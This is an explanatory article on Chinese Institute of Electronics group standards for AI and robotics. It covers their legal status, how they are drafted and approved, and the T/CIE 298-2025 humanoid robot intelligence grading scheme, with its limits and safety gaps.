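# Chinese Institute of Electronics group standards (T/CIE) on artificial intelligence and robotics

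## What a T/CIE group standard is

The Chinese Institute of Electronics (CIE) is a learned society founded in 1962. Since 2015 it has also written technical standards, which carry the prefix T/CIE. Some cover robots, AI models and intelligent devices, while others cover unrelated subjects such as production lines for LCD screens. Under Chinese law, each is a group standard (团体标准), a document that a society, association or industry alliance issues for voluntary use. English texts often call these "association standards".

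The state did not issue T/CIE 298-2025, which is part of the society's grading scheme for humanoid robots, and nobody has to follow it unless something else, such as a contract, obliges them to. Its number can look official to a foreign reader because Chinese national standards have similar codes.

### The five kinds of Chinese standard

The current version of China's Standardization Law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's (全国人大常委会) *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), sorts standards by who issues them into national, industry, local, group and enterprise standards. Only some national standards are mandatory for everyone.

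| Kind | Who issues it | Binding in itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National, mandatory (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorizes | Yes |
| National, recommended (GB/T) | The national standardization authority | No |
| Industry | A ministry, for its own sector | No |
| Local | Provincial authorities, or city authorities with provincial approval | No |
| Group (T/) | A society, association, chamber of commerce or alliance | No |
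| Enterprise | A company, alone or with others | No |

Mandatory national standards cover only health, the safety of life and property, national security, the environment, and the basic needs of economic and social management. Other laws and State Council decisions can make exceptions. Another national code, GB/Z, marks guidance documents.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issues industry standards for electronics and robotics, which are also recommendations. Ministries and provinces could issue mandatory standards before the 2017 revision, which generally abolished that power. If MIIT turns a T/CIE document into an industry standard, the document gains the ministry's backing but remains voluntary.

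### How group standards got their legal basis

Group standards had no legal status in China before 2018, though they were common abroad. In a reform plan of 11 March 2015, the State Council (国务院) (2015) explained why it wanted them. China had about 100,000 national, industry and local standards, all government-led, and 70 percent covered ordinary products and services. A national standard took three years on average to write. Nearly 2,000 standards shared a name with another, and some of these set conflicting technical values.

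As a remedy, the plan assigned the basics to government standards and relied on group and enterprise standards to make industry more competitive. Societies would need no administrative licence to issue a group standard, and market competition would eliminate poor standards. The State Council also ordered pilots with capable societies and alliances by the end of 2015, and CIE's standards work began with these pilots.

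Legislation took two more years. In April 2017 the head of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), Tian Shihong (田) (2017), in *关于《中华人民共和国标准化法（修订草案）》的说明*, presented a draft revision that only allowed lawfully established societies to make group standards. Local governments, ministries, companies and experts asked for stronger support and some rules on procedure, and the legislature's Law Committee rewrote the clause that August. It became Article 18 of the law, in force since 1 January 2018. Under it, the state encourages societies to bring market players together to write standards that meet "market and innovation needs". The process must be open, transparent and fair, and the society must support the content with investigation, experiment and argument.

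SAC and the Ministry of Civil Affairs, where national societies register, issued detailed rules for group standards on 9 January 2019. These replaced a trial version, as ANSI's *China Releases Finalized Version of Management Regulation for Association Standards* (2019) reported. Under Article 28, a society whose standard has worked well in use may apply to have it converted into a national, industry or local standard, according to a summary by SESEC (2019), a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

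The number of group standards then grew very fast. By the end of August 2026, China had more than 131,000, and 8,048 bodies had registered on the national platform to issue them, according to CCTV News (央视新闻) in *从“指南”到“规范” 新国标为团体标准化工作提出明确要求* (2026). Quality has been uneven. In *中国团体标准（2015—2024年）发展特征与趋势研究* (2025), Wang, Xu and colleagues (王, 许) analysed the titles of more than 100,000 group standards and described bodies that lack professional standards staff and prioritise quantity. In the services field, the ten bodies that issued the most standards had split 21 standards into 118 parts published separately. Publication also peaks every December, which the researchers think may be due to year-end performance reviews.

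On 10 October 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation responded with a national standard on how societies should develop group standards. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Societies must stay within their registered field, keep out content that harms fair competition, and have at least three member organizations behind each proposal. The May 2026 draft, available in English as SESEC's *Association Standardization* (2026), also barred societies from charging for participation in a standard or for a place among its signatories. The draft has a GB/T number, so the national standard is itself a recommended one, and much of the pressure on societies will presumably come from the clean-up campaign the regulator announced with it. CCTV News reported that authorities repealed 6,671 non-compliant group standards during trials in five provinces and cities in the first half of 2026.

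### What "voluntary" means in practice

Article 18 of the Standardization Law lets members of the issuing society adopt a group standard by agreement, and lets outsiders adopt it voluntarily on the society's terms. CIE cannot make a robot company follow a T/CIE standard, and the law has no penalty for a company that ignores one.

A group standard becomes binding on a company once the company declares that it applies the standard. Under Article 27, companies must disclose the number and name of the standards they apply, including group standards, and their products must meet the technical requirements of those standards. Article 36 makes a company liable in civil law if its product falls short. A manufacturer that listed T/CIE 298-2025 as the standard for its robot would therefore be liable to its customers if the robot failed to meet any technical requirement in the document. The standard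 would not bind a competitor that had not listed it.

A contract can also make a group standard binding. If a buyer writes a T/CIE number into the specification, the supplier must meet that standard as it would any other term. In a tender, a purchasing body can extend this requirement to every bidder by making conformity a condition of bidding. Article 29 of the 2019 rules, as summarized by SESEC, encourages government departments and local authorities to use group standards in industrial policy, administration, procurement, bidding, testing and certification. If a regulation requires conformity with a group standard, the standard is as binding as the regulation for the people the regulation covers. But Article 29 doesn't require authorities to use group standards, so a T/CIE number alone is not evidence that any authority has used the document in these ways.

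The law also forbids group standards from setting technical requirements below those of mandatory national standards. If a society publishes one that does and does not correct it when told to, authorities at provincial level or above can repeal it and publicly announce the repeal. Nobody may use a group standard to shut out competitors, and such abuse falls under the Anti-Monopoly Law.

CIE (中国电子学会) repeats both limits in its own management rules. But on the sign-off form attached to the drafting procedure that CIE has posted on the national platform, drafters are to tick either "mandatory standard" or "recommended standard". A society has no power to issue a mandatory standard, so the first box looks like a leftover from a government template.

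### CIE and the size of its programme

CIE's standards work covers electronic information technology and related fields, and it has close ties to government. Its management rules cite the Standardization Law, the 2019 rules and an MIIT policy on fostering group standards in industry and communications. They also provide for standards work that government departments commission from CIE. In December 2025 MIIT set up a standardization committee, MIIT/TC08, for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence (AI that perceives and acts through a physical body), with CIE as its secretariat.

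CIE was one of 39 standards bodies in SAC's 2015 pilot programme, according to USITO's *Chinese SDO Seeks Collaboration with IEEE on Association Standards Development*. USITO, which represents American technology companies in Beijing, was reporting on a visit to CIE by senior executives of IEEE, the US-based engineering society behind the Wi-Fi standards. The two sides discussed a plan to cooperate on association standards, so CIE was looking for foreign partners within a few years of the pilot.

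CIE slides from June 2017 list 15 published standards, 10 in development and 9 proposed, but it is unclear whether these figures cover all of CIE's standards or only those on robots. The society then had technical committees for robots, the Internet of Things, green data centres and clean rooms. Its priorities for 2017 were smart robots, interoperability (whether equipment from different makers works together) and functional safety (whether a machine stays safe when its control system fails).

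CIE's group standards also cover subjects other than robots. According to CEEDI's *Kick-off meeting on LCD standard is successfully held* (2019), an engineering design company held the kick-off meeting in April 2019 for a CIE group standard on environmental data from LCD production lines. The company led the drafting, and the director of CIE's certification centre attended the meeting.

Serial numbers are the best guide to a more recent total. CIE's rules give every standard a sequence number, so T/CIE 298-2025 suggests that the society had issued about 300 standards by 2025, less any numbers it skipped and any standards it has since withdrawn. This rough estimate would be about 0.2 percent of the 131,000 Chinese group standards and well above the average of about 16 for each of the 8,048 registered bodies.

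### Reading the number T/CIE 298-2025

Article 6 of the management rules sets the order of the elements. The letter T comes first and marks a group standard, from *tuanti*, Chinese for "group". The society's code, CIE, comes after the slash, followed by the serial number, 298, and the year, 2025.

A T/CIE number does not show what the standard is about, such as a humanoid robot or a clean room, or whether anyone has adopted it. If a T/CIE document became an industry or national standard, it would get a new number in that series, but the T/CIE number would not show the change.

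### T/CIE and T/CESA

T/CIE is easy to confuse with T/CESA, the code for standards from the China Electronics Standardization Association (中国电子工业标准化技术协会), a separate electronics body that also issues AI standards. CESA has also worked with the ministry for years. In January 2015, MIIT (工业和信息化部) directed the public to CESA's website to read and comment on draft national and industry standards for electronics, in the notice *37项电子行业国家标准和78项电子、通信行业标准报批公示* (2015).

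Many societies have started writing AI standards. Wang and colleagues studied group standards from nationally registered bodies with "intelligent" in the title, and found the term "artificial intelligence" 23 times in those from 2018 to 2021 and 137 times in those from 2022 on. CESA has been one of the more active societies. Its *13项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2025), a list of new releases, includes T/CESA 1436.1-2025, a framework for testing large language models. (The ".1" marks the first part of a multi-part standard.) A longer CESA list, *28项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表*, includes standards for AI servers, links between AI chips, running language models, platforms for building AI agents, and models in government and finance. Its only robotics entry is a guide to digital transformation for small and medium-sized robot makers.

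The same list shows that one document can belong to two series. CESA and the China Information Association jointly published T/CESA 1463-2025, on pooling different kinds of computing hardware, and the document also carries the association's own number.

CESA also publishes much faster. Its November 2025 list starts at number 1433, and by March 2026 the numbers in CESA's *14项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2026) had passed 1500. That is around 70 numbers in four months, while CIE took about ten years to reach 298. Some of the difference comes from how finely CESA divides a subject. Of the 28 standards in the longer list, 15 deal with "smart" canals, sluice stations and pumping stations. Each type of structure has five documents, and the five titles are almost the same from one type to the next.

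## How a T/CIE standard is proposed, drafted and approved

CIE has posted two procedures for writing its standards. They differ on who may propose a standard, who sees the draft and who votes on it. CIE uploaded the first, *中国电子学会标准制修订工作程序*, to its website in May 2020. The second, *团体标准制修定工作程序*, is on the national group-standards platform and is undated. The website procedure is probably the current one, though CIE has not confirmed this in either document.

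CIE's management rules divide the work between two levels of committee. A technical committee, the expert body for one field such as robots, organizes the drafting and is responsible for the technical content. The CIE Standardization Committee, which works under the society's council, approves projects and publishes the finished standards. CIE's Standards and Certification Centre is the Standardization Committee's secretariat.

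### From proposal to publication

Under the website procedure, a proposal must come from a CIE member (a person or an organization), a technical committee, or one of the society's branches, which include its professional divisions and expert committees. Members normally go first to the branch or technical committee for their field. If their field has neither, they can go straight to the Standardization Committee.

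On the proposal form, proposers describe the problem the standard would solve, its main chapters, its relationship to existing Chinese and foreign standards, and any intellectual property problems. They also state whether the technology is stable and, if not, when they expect it to be.

The secretariat checks the form and may consult interested parties. The form then goes to a meeting of the Standardization Committee's directors (主任办公会), who consider the market for the standard, its technical novelty, its overlap with other standards and its fit with state policy. If they agree, CIE adds the project to its standards plan.

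The organization or person in charge then writes the draft, following GB/T 1.1, the national standard on how to write standards. The drafters must also write an explanatory memorandum (编制说明) that records who took part, the principles behind the main provisions, what tests the drafters ran, how the standard fits with existing law, and any intellectual property issues.

Next, the branch or technical committee asks its members to comment on the draft, normally within 30 days. CIE can also choose to consult the public, depending on how the standard will be used. The drafters enter every comment in a table, with the clause it concerns, the organization that made it, how they handled it and why. They also record how many organizations received the draft and how many replied.

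The drafters can ask for a vote once they believe that the draft is technically correct and that the interested parties agree. They must first explain how they handled the comments and how the standard might affect technology and the market. The branch or technical committee then votes online, by post or at a meeting. Anyone who votes against the draft must give technical reasons, or CIE counts the vote as an approval.

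After a successful vote, the papers go back to the Standardization Committee. Its secretariat checks only whether the drafters followed the procedure. The directors also consider law, policy, overlap with other standards and the likely effect on industry, but they normally accept the view of the branch or technical committee on technical correctness. If they notice a technical problem, they can ask that body to explain it, and the body must then solve it before resubmitting the standard. A mistake that the specialists missed could therefore easily remain in the approved standard.

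Once the directors approve the standard, the secretariat publishes it on a public standards platform, and the branch or technical committee promotes and explains it. The branch or committee must also review the standard "periodically", but the procedure sets no interval. Any CIE member can suggest a review. The China Electronic Components Association has stricter rules (中国电子元件行业协会, 2024). It must review its group standards at least every five years, and it automatically cancels any project that takes longer than 18 months to publish.

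### The procedure on the national platform

The platform procedure is more open. Any government body, industry association, company or individual may propose a standard, with a first draft attached. Once the Standardization Committee approves the project, the secretariat posts it online for a month and settles any objections before adding it to the plan. The drafters' text later goes online for at least a month, while committee members comment on it.

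A review group, which includes outside specialists and members of CIE's expert committee, then examines the draft and the drafters' response to the comments. If the group approves the draft, the whole Standardization Committee checks the procedure and votes.

| | CIE website (uploaded May 2020) | National platform (undated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may propose | CIE members, branches and technical committees | Anyone |
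| Public notice of the project | Not required | One month |
| Comments on the draft | Normally 30 days, internal; public consultation optional | At least one month, public and internal |
| Outside experts | Encouraged before the vote | Required in the review group |
| Who votes | The branch or technical committee | The whole Standardization Committee |
| Approval needed | Three-quarters of those voting, if more than two-thirds vote | Two-thirds of all members |

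It is unclear which procedure is in force, since neither repeals the other, but the details suggest it is the website version. That version refers to the same technical committees as the management rules, which CIE wrote after the national rules of January 2019. The platform version refers to "sub-technical committees" (分技术委员会), which do not appear in the management rules. Its sign-off form also has the odd "mandatory standard" box, which is missing from the website form. CIE may have left an old file on the platform. If so, outsiders who look there will think that CIE has to consult the public more than it does.

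CIE encourages its branches and technical committees to adopt stricter procedures of their own and file them with the secretariat, so individual committees may be more open than the website procedure requires.

### How many votes a standard needs

Suppose the voting body has 30 members. Under the website procedure, more than two-thirds of them (at least 21) must vote, and three-quarters of those voting must approve. If 21 vote, the standard needs 16 approvals. The platform procedure requires 20 approvals, however many members vote.

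Under the platform's rules, an absent member therefore counts against the standard as much as an opponent does. Under the website's rules, absences can lower the number of approvals needed, as long as at least 21 members vote. The two thresholds are equal, at 20 approvals, when 26 members vote. If all 30 vote, the website's rules are stricter and require 23.

The rule on objections can also change the result. If 21 members vote, 13 for and 8 against, the standard is three approvals short. But if three of the eight opponents gave no technical reasons, CIE would count their votes as approvals, and the standard would pass with 16. A member might object that a grading scale favours one company's robots, or that the market does not need the scale yet. These objections are serious but not obviously technical, and the procedure does not specify who decides whether a reason qualifies.

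These thresholds also apply to different people. Under the website's procedure, specialists in the field vote, and the directors' meeting that follows has no stated voting threshold. Under the platform's procedure, the Standardization Committee votes. It covers all of CIE's fields and relies on the review group for technical advice. Sixteen approvals from robot specialists might well be better evidence of a standard's technical quality than 20 from the wider committee, but the platform's procedure better shows that people outside the field had a chance to object.

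### Who wrote T/CIE 298-2025

The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center led the drafting of T/CIE 298-2025, according to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025). The other drafting organizations include the humanoid robot centres in Shanghai and Zhejiang, the robot makers UBTech and Unitree, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT. Like UBTech and Unitree, the Beijing centre develops a humanoid robot, Tiangong, that could be graded under the standard.

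China Daily reported the release on 28 May 2025 but did not give a full list of drafters or the dates of the proposal, consultation and vote. CIE's explanatory memorandum should contain the list and an account of the work, but neither of CIE's procedures requires the society to publish the memorandum.

Such an explanatory memorandum can reveal a lot, as one for a non-CIE group standard shows. The drafters published it in August 2025 with the consultation draft of a T/CEEIA standard for testing how long humanoid robots run between failures. The standard's 14 drafting organizations include the Beijing centre, Unitree, UBTech, AgiBot, Xiaomi's robotics company and the robot maker Fourier, as well as testing and certification companies.

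According to the memorandum, the drafters surveyed the market and wrote a first draft in October 2024, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association reviewed and approved the project in November. The lead organization publicly invited others to join in May 2025 and collected comments within the working group in June. Any company that responded to the invitation therefore started from a draft that others had written about seven months earlier.

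At least three organizations (the Beijing centre, UBTech and Unitree) helped write both standards. More overlap is likely because MIIT's plan for its humanoid robot committee, now MIIT/TC08, also includes members from companies, research institutes and universities.

### Should robot makers write the scale?

Robot makers have robots to test and have seen how they fail in use, so they know things that a committee of outsiders would struggle to find out. Zhu Jie, a vice president of AgiBot, told the *Economic Information Daily* (经济参考报) in June 2026 that companies would draw on trials in factories, homes, shops and inspection work to improve standards. Zhu was discussing an MIIT standard on testing embodied intelligence, but the argument applies equally to a T/CIE grading scale. Without such experience, drafters could easily choose tests that are impossible to run or have little to do with useful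 work.

Makers also benefit from a standard. Zhu expected common tests to make different technical approaches comparable and lower development costs. A UBTech representative told the same newspaper that standards would help the industry grow without blind trial and error.

The companies that draft the standard also sell the robots it grades, which creates a conflict of interest. China Daily described T/CIE 298-2025 as a reference for product design, performance benchmarking and "capability declarations", so a company could use its robot's level in advertising or in a bid. A drafter could argue for a boundary between two levels that its own robot just clears, or for more weight on walking if its robot walks well but handles objects badly. Even a drafter that didn't try to influence the criteria this way would know them early and could start designing for them before its competitors.

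There is no public evidence that any drafter of T/CIE 298-2025 did these things. The best reply to the worry is that the drafters compete with one another. UBTech and Unitree each have little reason to accept a boundary that favors the other, and the research academy has no humanoid robot to sell. The scale is also voluntary, so buyers can ignore it.

This reply works better against the concern about favouritism towards one drafter than against the concern about interests that all the makers share. Every maker involved in the drafting might prefer levels that are easy to reach, or criteria that suit the robots already on sale. That would disadvantage buyers and smaller makers, who may not have been involved. The *Economic Information Daily* counted more than 140 Chinese makers of complete humanoid robots in 2025, with over 330 models between them, and only a small share of these companies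 could have taken part.

The fact that the scale is voluntary is also less reassuring if the government adopts a similar one. In November 2026, MIIT issued an industry standard that grades humanoid robots on the same four dimensions, 中金在线 reported in *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026).

Some Chinese officials are wary of grading standards in general. When Guangdong's market regulator (广东省市场监督管理局) invited proposals for local standards in 2024, it announced strict control over any that involve scoring, grading, assessment or appraisal. It also told applicants to leave to companies the standards that companies could write themselves, which favours industry drafting. The policy doesn't cover group standards, but the strict control suggests that the regulator sees a particular risk in grading standards.

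### Safeguards in CIE's rules

CIE's management rules prohibit restricting competition. This ban would cover a blatant case, such as a scale written so that only one company's robot could reach the top level. It would be much harder to apply to a boundary between levels that slightly favours one design, because the drafters could probably give a plausible technical reason for it.

The patent rules address the risk that a company gets its own technology written into a standard and then charges everyone who follows it. Participants must disclose relevant patents promptly, and CIE must obtain a licensing statement from the owner of any patent that is essential to the standard. But the rules set no deadline for disclosure, no penalty for hiding a patent and no limit on the licence fee. These gaps may not matter much for a grading scale, since a company can usually measure what a robot does without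 copying its technology. A standard for a connector or a communication protocol would carry more risk.

The national rules of 2019 bar drafters and experts from their organizations from voting in the technical review of a group standard. Neither CIE procedure includes this ban, but CIE's management rules defer to national rules on anything they leave out, so it should apply to CIE's votes as well. If the committee in the earlier example had 30 members and six worked for drafting organizations, only 24 could vote. It is unclear whether CIE would then calculate the two-thirds turnout from 30 or from 24.

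The table of comments could be the most useful safeguard. If a competitor objected to a boundary between levels, the table would show the objection and the drafters' reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The directors receive the table before they approve the standard, but CIE does not have to publish it, so buyers and rival makers may not see how the drafters settled a dispute.

CIE's rules do not set out a way to complain. The components association accepts written complaints from any person or organization, at any stage, if they include reasons and evidence. The nearest equivalent at CIE is a request to review a published standard. Under the website procedure, CIE invites only members to make one, and the request goes to the branch or technical committee that approved the standard's technical content.

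### Who pays for the drafting

Neither the management rules nor the two procedures mention fees, so it is unclear whether UBTech, Unitree or any other drafter paid to take part in T/CIE 298-2025. Charging would not be unusual, since at the components association the lead organization and other participants share the cost of writing a standard on a non-profit basis.

Even a modest charge could affect who writes a standard, because a large robot maker can afford it more easily than a start-up or a group of users. The May 2026 draft of the new national standard on group standards would ban charges for participation, but it is unclear whether the ban would cover cost sharing, as practised by the components association.

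## What the robot and AI standards require

CIE's standards on robots and AI are hard for outsiders to get access to. None of the three recent ones in the table appears to have a free full text, and only T/CIE 298-2025 has public summaries with any detail.

| Number | Subject | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T/CIE 257-2024 | Quality requirements for large-model systems, part 1: text | Title |
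| T/CIE 258-2024 | Technical requirements and tests for all-in-one machines for assisted programming | Title |
| T/CIE 298-2025 | Grading the intelligence of humanoid robots | Summaries of the dimensions, steps and indicators |

CIE has probably issued other standards in these fields, since smart robots were already a priority for it in 2017. It is unclear whether any T/CIE standard covers AI chips.

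### The four dimensions of T/CIE 298-2025

T/CIE 298-2025 grades humanoid robots on four dimensions, which China Daily defined in its report on the release:

- Perception and cognition (P) is the ability to take in and understand information about the surroundings and the robot's own state, and to reason and build knowledge from it.
- Decision-making and learning (D) covers reasoning, planning tasks and making decisions as conditions change.
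- Execution (E) covers control of the joints and hands, balance, navigation and complex tasks.
- Collaboration and interaction (C) is the ability to communicate and work with people, other robots and the environment.

Each dimension has five steps. A review by robotics researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University, Xu, Guo and colleagues' *Research Progress on Embodied Intelligent Robots*, gives the core ability at each step:

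| Step | Perception (P) | Decision-making (D) | Execution (E) | Collaboration (C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Senses in one mode | Follows rules | Basic movement | Responds in one mode |
| 2 | Combines several modes | Simple reasoning | Coordinates several tasks | Understands several modes |
| 3 | Understands a scene | Plans tasks and learns | Uses tools | Recognizes emotions |
| 4 | Understands across fields | Transfers knowledge | Complex manipulation | Personalized interaction |
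| 5 | Builds its own knowledge | Improves itself | Human-like dexterity | Coordinates with a group |

A "mode" here is a type of input, such as vision, sound or touch. A robot at step 1 in every area might use only a camera, follow fixed rules, walk, and respond only to speech.

The standard also has five overall levels, L1 to L5. Both sources report that intelligence rises from one level to the next, but neither describes the overall levels separately from the steps.

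The perception and decision-making dimensions overlap. Both definitions include reasoning, and China Daily's definition of decision-making also includes "precise perception". A robot that sees a wet floor and walks onto it anyway may have failed to understand the danger, or understood it and chosen badly. If an assessor counted the mistake in both dimensions, one weakness would lower two scores.

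The order of the steps is also debatable, especially in collaboration. Group coordination is at step 5, two steps above recognizing emotions, but fleets of wheeled warehouse robots already coordinate without recognizing anyone's emotions. If a robot must master every earlier step first, a factory robot could be rated no higher than C2 because it can't recognize emotions, even though it doesn't need to. If it can skip steps, a fairly simple machine could reach C5. The summaries don't specify whether a robot can skip steps, though the full standard may well do so.

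### Indicators and tests

China Daily reports that there are 22 primary indicators below the four dimensions, but it does not list them or say how they are divided. If all 22 belong to the four dimensions, the split must be uneven, because 22 is not divisible by four. Adding up the indicators would then give some dimensions more weight than others.

China Daily also reported "over 100 technical terms". This could refer to a long glossary, or it may be a mistranslation of 技术条款, "technical clauses", since 条款 can mean the terms of a contract. One requirement for each of 22 indicators at each of five levels would make 110, which fits the second reading, but no Chinese source confirms it.

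It is also unclear how an assessor tests any indicator. To test "uses tools", for example, an assessor would need to know which tools the robot must use, how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. A robot that turns a screw once in ten attempts has used a tool, but it would be too unreliable for most factories. The standard might set a success rate or leave the decision to the assessor.

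It is also unclear who does the testing. If makers can test their own robots, two companies could use tasks of very different difficulty and both declare the same level.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *Humanoid robot dataset application* (2025) shows what some of the missing rules could look like. It is a consultation draft for grading the data that developers use to train household robots. It requires an odd number of assessors, at least three, and a report detailed enough for others to repeat the test, including the equipment, its calibration and the test environment. The assessors would still gather their evidence mainly from interviews and documents, and much would depend on their judgment.

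### Grading a warehouse robot

A hypothetical humanoid robot moves boxes in a warehouse. It can tell a box that has fallen into the aisle from one that belongs on a shelf, so it understands a scene (P3). It plans its own route and learns from failed grasps (D3). It opens boxes with a cutter, so it uses tools (E3). But it only responds to typed orders from the warehouse computer (C1).

The public descriptions support this profile, P3 D3 E3 C1, though only loosely, because they don't say how well the robot must do each thing. They give no rule for turning the profile into an overall level. Several rules would be plausible, and they give different results:

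| Possible rule (not taken from the standard) | Overall level |
| --- | --- |
| The lowest step counts | L1 |
| The average of 2.5, rounded down | L2 |
| The average of 2.5, rounded up | L3 |
| The highest step reached in at least three dimensions | L3 |

The same robot could therefore be at the bottom of the scale or in the middle, depending on a rule that buyers cannot look up. The rule would also affect what makers work on. If the lowest step set the overall grade, this maker could raise the robot's grade only by improving how the robot communicates, even if customers wanted faster packing.

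### What a single grade hides

A second hypothetical robot greets visitors at a reception desk. It understands scenes, plans and learns as well as the warehouse robot, and it also recognizes emotions, but it can only make basic movements. Its profile is P3 D3 E1 C3.

These two robots' profiles contain the same numbers in a different order, so any rule that treats the four dimensions equally must give them the same grade, even though neither could do the other's job. Giving execution more weight would separate them, but the right weights depend on the job, since execution matters more in a warehouse and communication matters more at a reception desk.

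Four dimensions with five steps each allow 625 profiles, which the standard reduces to five levels. If a robot's lowest step determined its level, L1 could include very different robots. It would cover 369 of the 625 profiles, including that of a robot at step 1 in collaboration and step 5 in everything else. That is 59 percent of the profiles but not necessarily 59 percent of robots, because some profiles are more common than others.

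A single grade is still useful because an official or buyer with no knowledge of robotics can understand it quickly, and a tender can set a minimum level in one line. Ruan Qingsong, an economist at Tongji University, argued more broadly that grades give policymakers a basis for support and help companies choose a direction that suits their strengths. He was discussing a similar scheme in Shanghai in an interview the university published as *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025). The benefit to companies seems to require the separate scores, since an overall level doesn't show a company its strengths.

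China Daily reported that the framework draws on grading systems for autonomous driving and industrial robots. A single level works fairly well for driving, because the levels mostly depend on how much of one task the car does without a person. A humanoid robot, however, may have many tasks that need different abilities.

An alternative scale by the researchers Yequan Wang and Aixin Sun, described by Xu and colleagues, defines each level by the range of tasks a robot can do. A robot at the first level reliably does one well-defined task, and a robot at the second can break an instruction into simpler actions. A robot at the fourth handles many tasks well that it has not seen before. The scale still leaves out a lot of detail, but its levels describe what an owner could ask the robot to do.

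Another option is to keep the scores separate. *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (2026), by Jordan, Kraus and colleagues at the German research organization Fraunhofer, sets out maturity scales for individual capabilities, such as mobility. The simplest fix for T/CIE 298-2025 would be to print the separate scores next to the level, as in "L2 (P3 D3 E3 C1)". The standard may already require this, but the public summaries do not mention it.

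### The Shanghai scheme and the "world's first" claim

China Daily called T/CIE 298-2025 the world's first standard for grading the intelligence of humanoid robots. Several months earlier, Shanghai had released two related guides, one that grades humanoid robots from L1 to L4 and another that grades embodied intelligence from G1 to G5.

| | T/CIE 298-2025 | Shanghai robot guide | Shanghai embodied intelligence guide |
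| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels | L1 to L5 | L1 to L4 | G1 to G5 |
| Basis | Perception, decision-making, execution, collaboration | Intelligence, work, manipulation, movement | Perception, cognition, decision-making, autonomy |
| Released | May 2025 | By January 2025 | October 2024 |

Xing Boyang, a research director at the Shanghai humanoid robot centre that helped release the guides, said in the interview Tongji University published on 10 January 2025 that the robot guide's levels define a robot's "degree of intelligence" as well as its physical abilities. A standard grading humanoid robots' intelligence therefore existed at least four months before CIE's.

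T/CIE 298-2025 may be the first standard devoted entirely to the intelligence of humanoid robots, because the Shanghai robot guide also covers uses and physical abilities, and the other guide isn't limited to humanoids. But the China Daily article would probably lead readers to think that nobody had graded these robots before, which is wrong.

Such claims are common in this field. Fraunhofer's *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* web page, which presents the German scales, says that a comprehensive and comparable evaluation model "has been lacking" until now. The white paper it is based on dates from March 2026, well after both Chinese schemes.

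The levels in the Shanghai embodied intelligence guide, T/SAIAS 016-2024, are broader than those in CIE's scale. Xu and colleagues summarize them in three bands. Systems at G1 rely on preset rules or simple perception. At G2 and G3, they combine several kinds of sensing, adapt to changes and keep learning from data. At G4 and G5, they make their own decisions and carry out complex tasks, which counts as general intelligence under the guide.

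Shanghai's design differs from CIE's mainly in that it grades the robot and the embodied intelligence technology separately. This has some advantages, because the same AI model can run in different bodies and a company can replace the model without changing the hardware. Under CIE's scheme, a software update could raise or lower a robot's steps in perception, decision-making and even execution. It is unclear whether the maker would then have to grade the robot again.

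L3 is the middle level on CIE's scale but the second highest on Shanghai's, so an advertisement for an "L3 humanoid robot" is ambiguous unless it names the standard.

Xing also said it is difficult to decide what counts as a humanoid robot rather than a "pan-humanoid" one. Many warehouse floors are flat, so a maker might put a human-like upper body on wheels. Xu and colleagues consider this an important type of robot. CIE's definition of execution includes dynamic balance, which is much harder on two legs than on a stable wheeled base. The standard might exclude the wheeled robot, exempt it from the balance tests, or let it pass them easily.

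### Safety in the robot standard

T/CIE 298-2025 includes a "general safety baseline", according to China Daily. The name suggests a minimum for robots at every level, but the newspaper did not describe what the baseline requires. It is unclear whether a robot that fails it can still receive a grade.

The only other mention of safety is in the definition of collaboration, which includes communicating and working with people safely. But none of the 20 core abilities that Xu and colleagues list is about safety. A high level therefore mostly shows what a robot can do, and a stronger, more independent robot could easily be more dangerous.

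The Shanghai draft on training data instead makes safety one of six dimensions and divides it into five levels. Data at the first level trains a robot to work behind a barrier, away from people. At the second, the robot recognizes people nearby and stops if it hits someone. At the third, it anticipates dangers, such as a pan catching fire, and can turn off the gas. By the fifth, it predicts that an elderly person might slip in the bathroom and puts down a mat.

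If safety were one score among several and the grade were their average, a maker could offset poor safety with better perception. A separate safety baseline that every robot must pass would prevent that.

The disadvantage is that robots at different levels work in very different conditions. An L1 robot that repeats one movement in a fenced area needs fewer safeguards than an L5 robot that chooses its own actions in a care home, so a baseline low enough for the L1 robot might be inadequate for the L5 robot. CIE could solve this by adding stricter requirements at higher levels, and the full standard may already do so.

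The graded safety scale in the Shanghai draft can also mislead, because it measures how well a robot can protect people while working among them. A robot behind a barrier is at the lowest level, though it may be the least likely to hurt anyone. Some of the examples are careless. For infant care, the lowest level describes a robot working in a nursery with nobody in it.

China Daily also reported that T/CIE 298-2025 matches robots to typical uses, and that humanoid robots are expected to spread in logistics, manufacturing, research and education, commercial services, elderly care and special operations. The article did not explain which level suits which use. A minimum level for elderly care would be a real safety measure if the levels included strict safety requirements, but it could give families false confidence if they mainly measured ability.

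### Standards for language models and programming machines

T/CIE 257-2024 covers the quality of systems built on large models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and its first part deals with text. The title does not specify which qualities the standard covers, but they could include accuracy, speed or the refusal of harmful requests. The test method and pass mark are also unknown.

The equivalent national document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (GB/T 45288.2-2025), is easier to check because its text is public. It has separate metrics for understanding and generation, and a chapter on test methods.

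T/CIE 258-2024 (辅助编程一体机技术要求及测试规范) covers an "all-in-one machine" for assisted programming, a term that usually means hardware and software sold as one product. The title mentions both technical requirements and tests, so the standard should at least explain how to check a machine, but it is unclear what the machine must do or what result counts as a pass. A separate national guidance document, GB/Z 177-2026, sets intelligence grades for AI terminals, according to CGTN's *China unveils new national standards for AI terminal intelligence grading* (2026).

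Neither the title of T/CIE 257-2024 nor that of T/CIE 258-2024 mentions safety, so buyers should not take a supplier's claim to meet either standard as evidence that a product is safe. Buyers can hold a supplier to a standard it has declared only if they know what the standard requires, so they would need to ask for the text and the test results before signing a contract.

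## Whether the standards became industry or national standards

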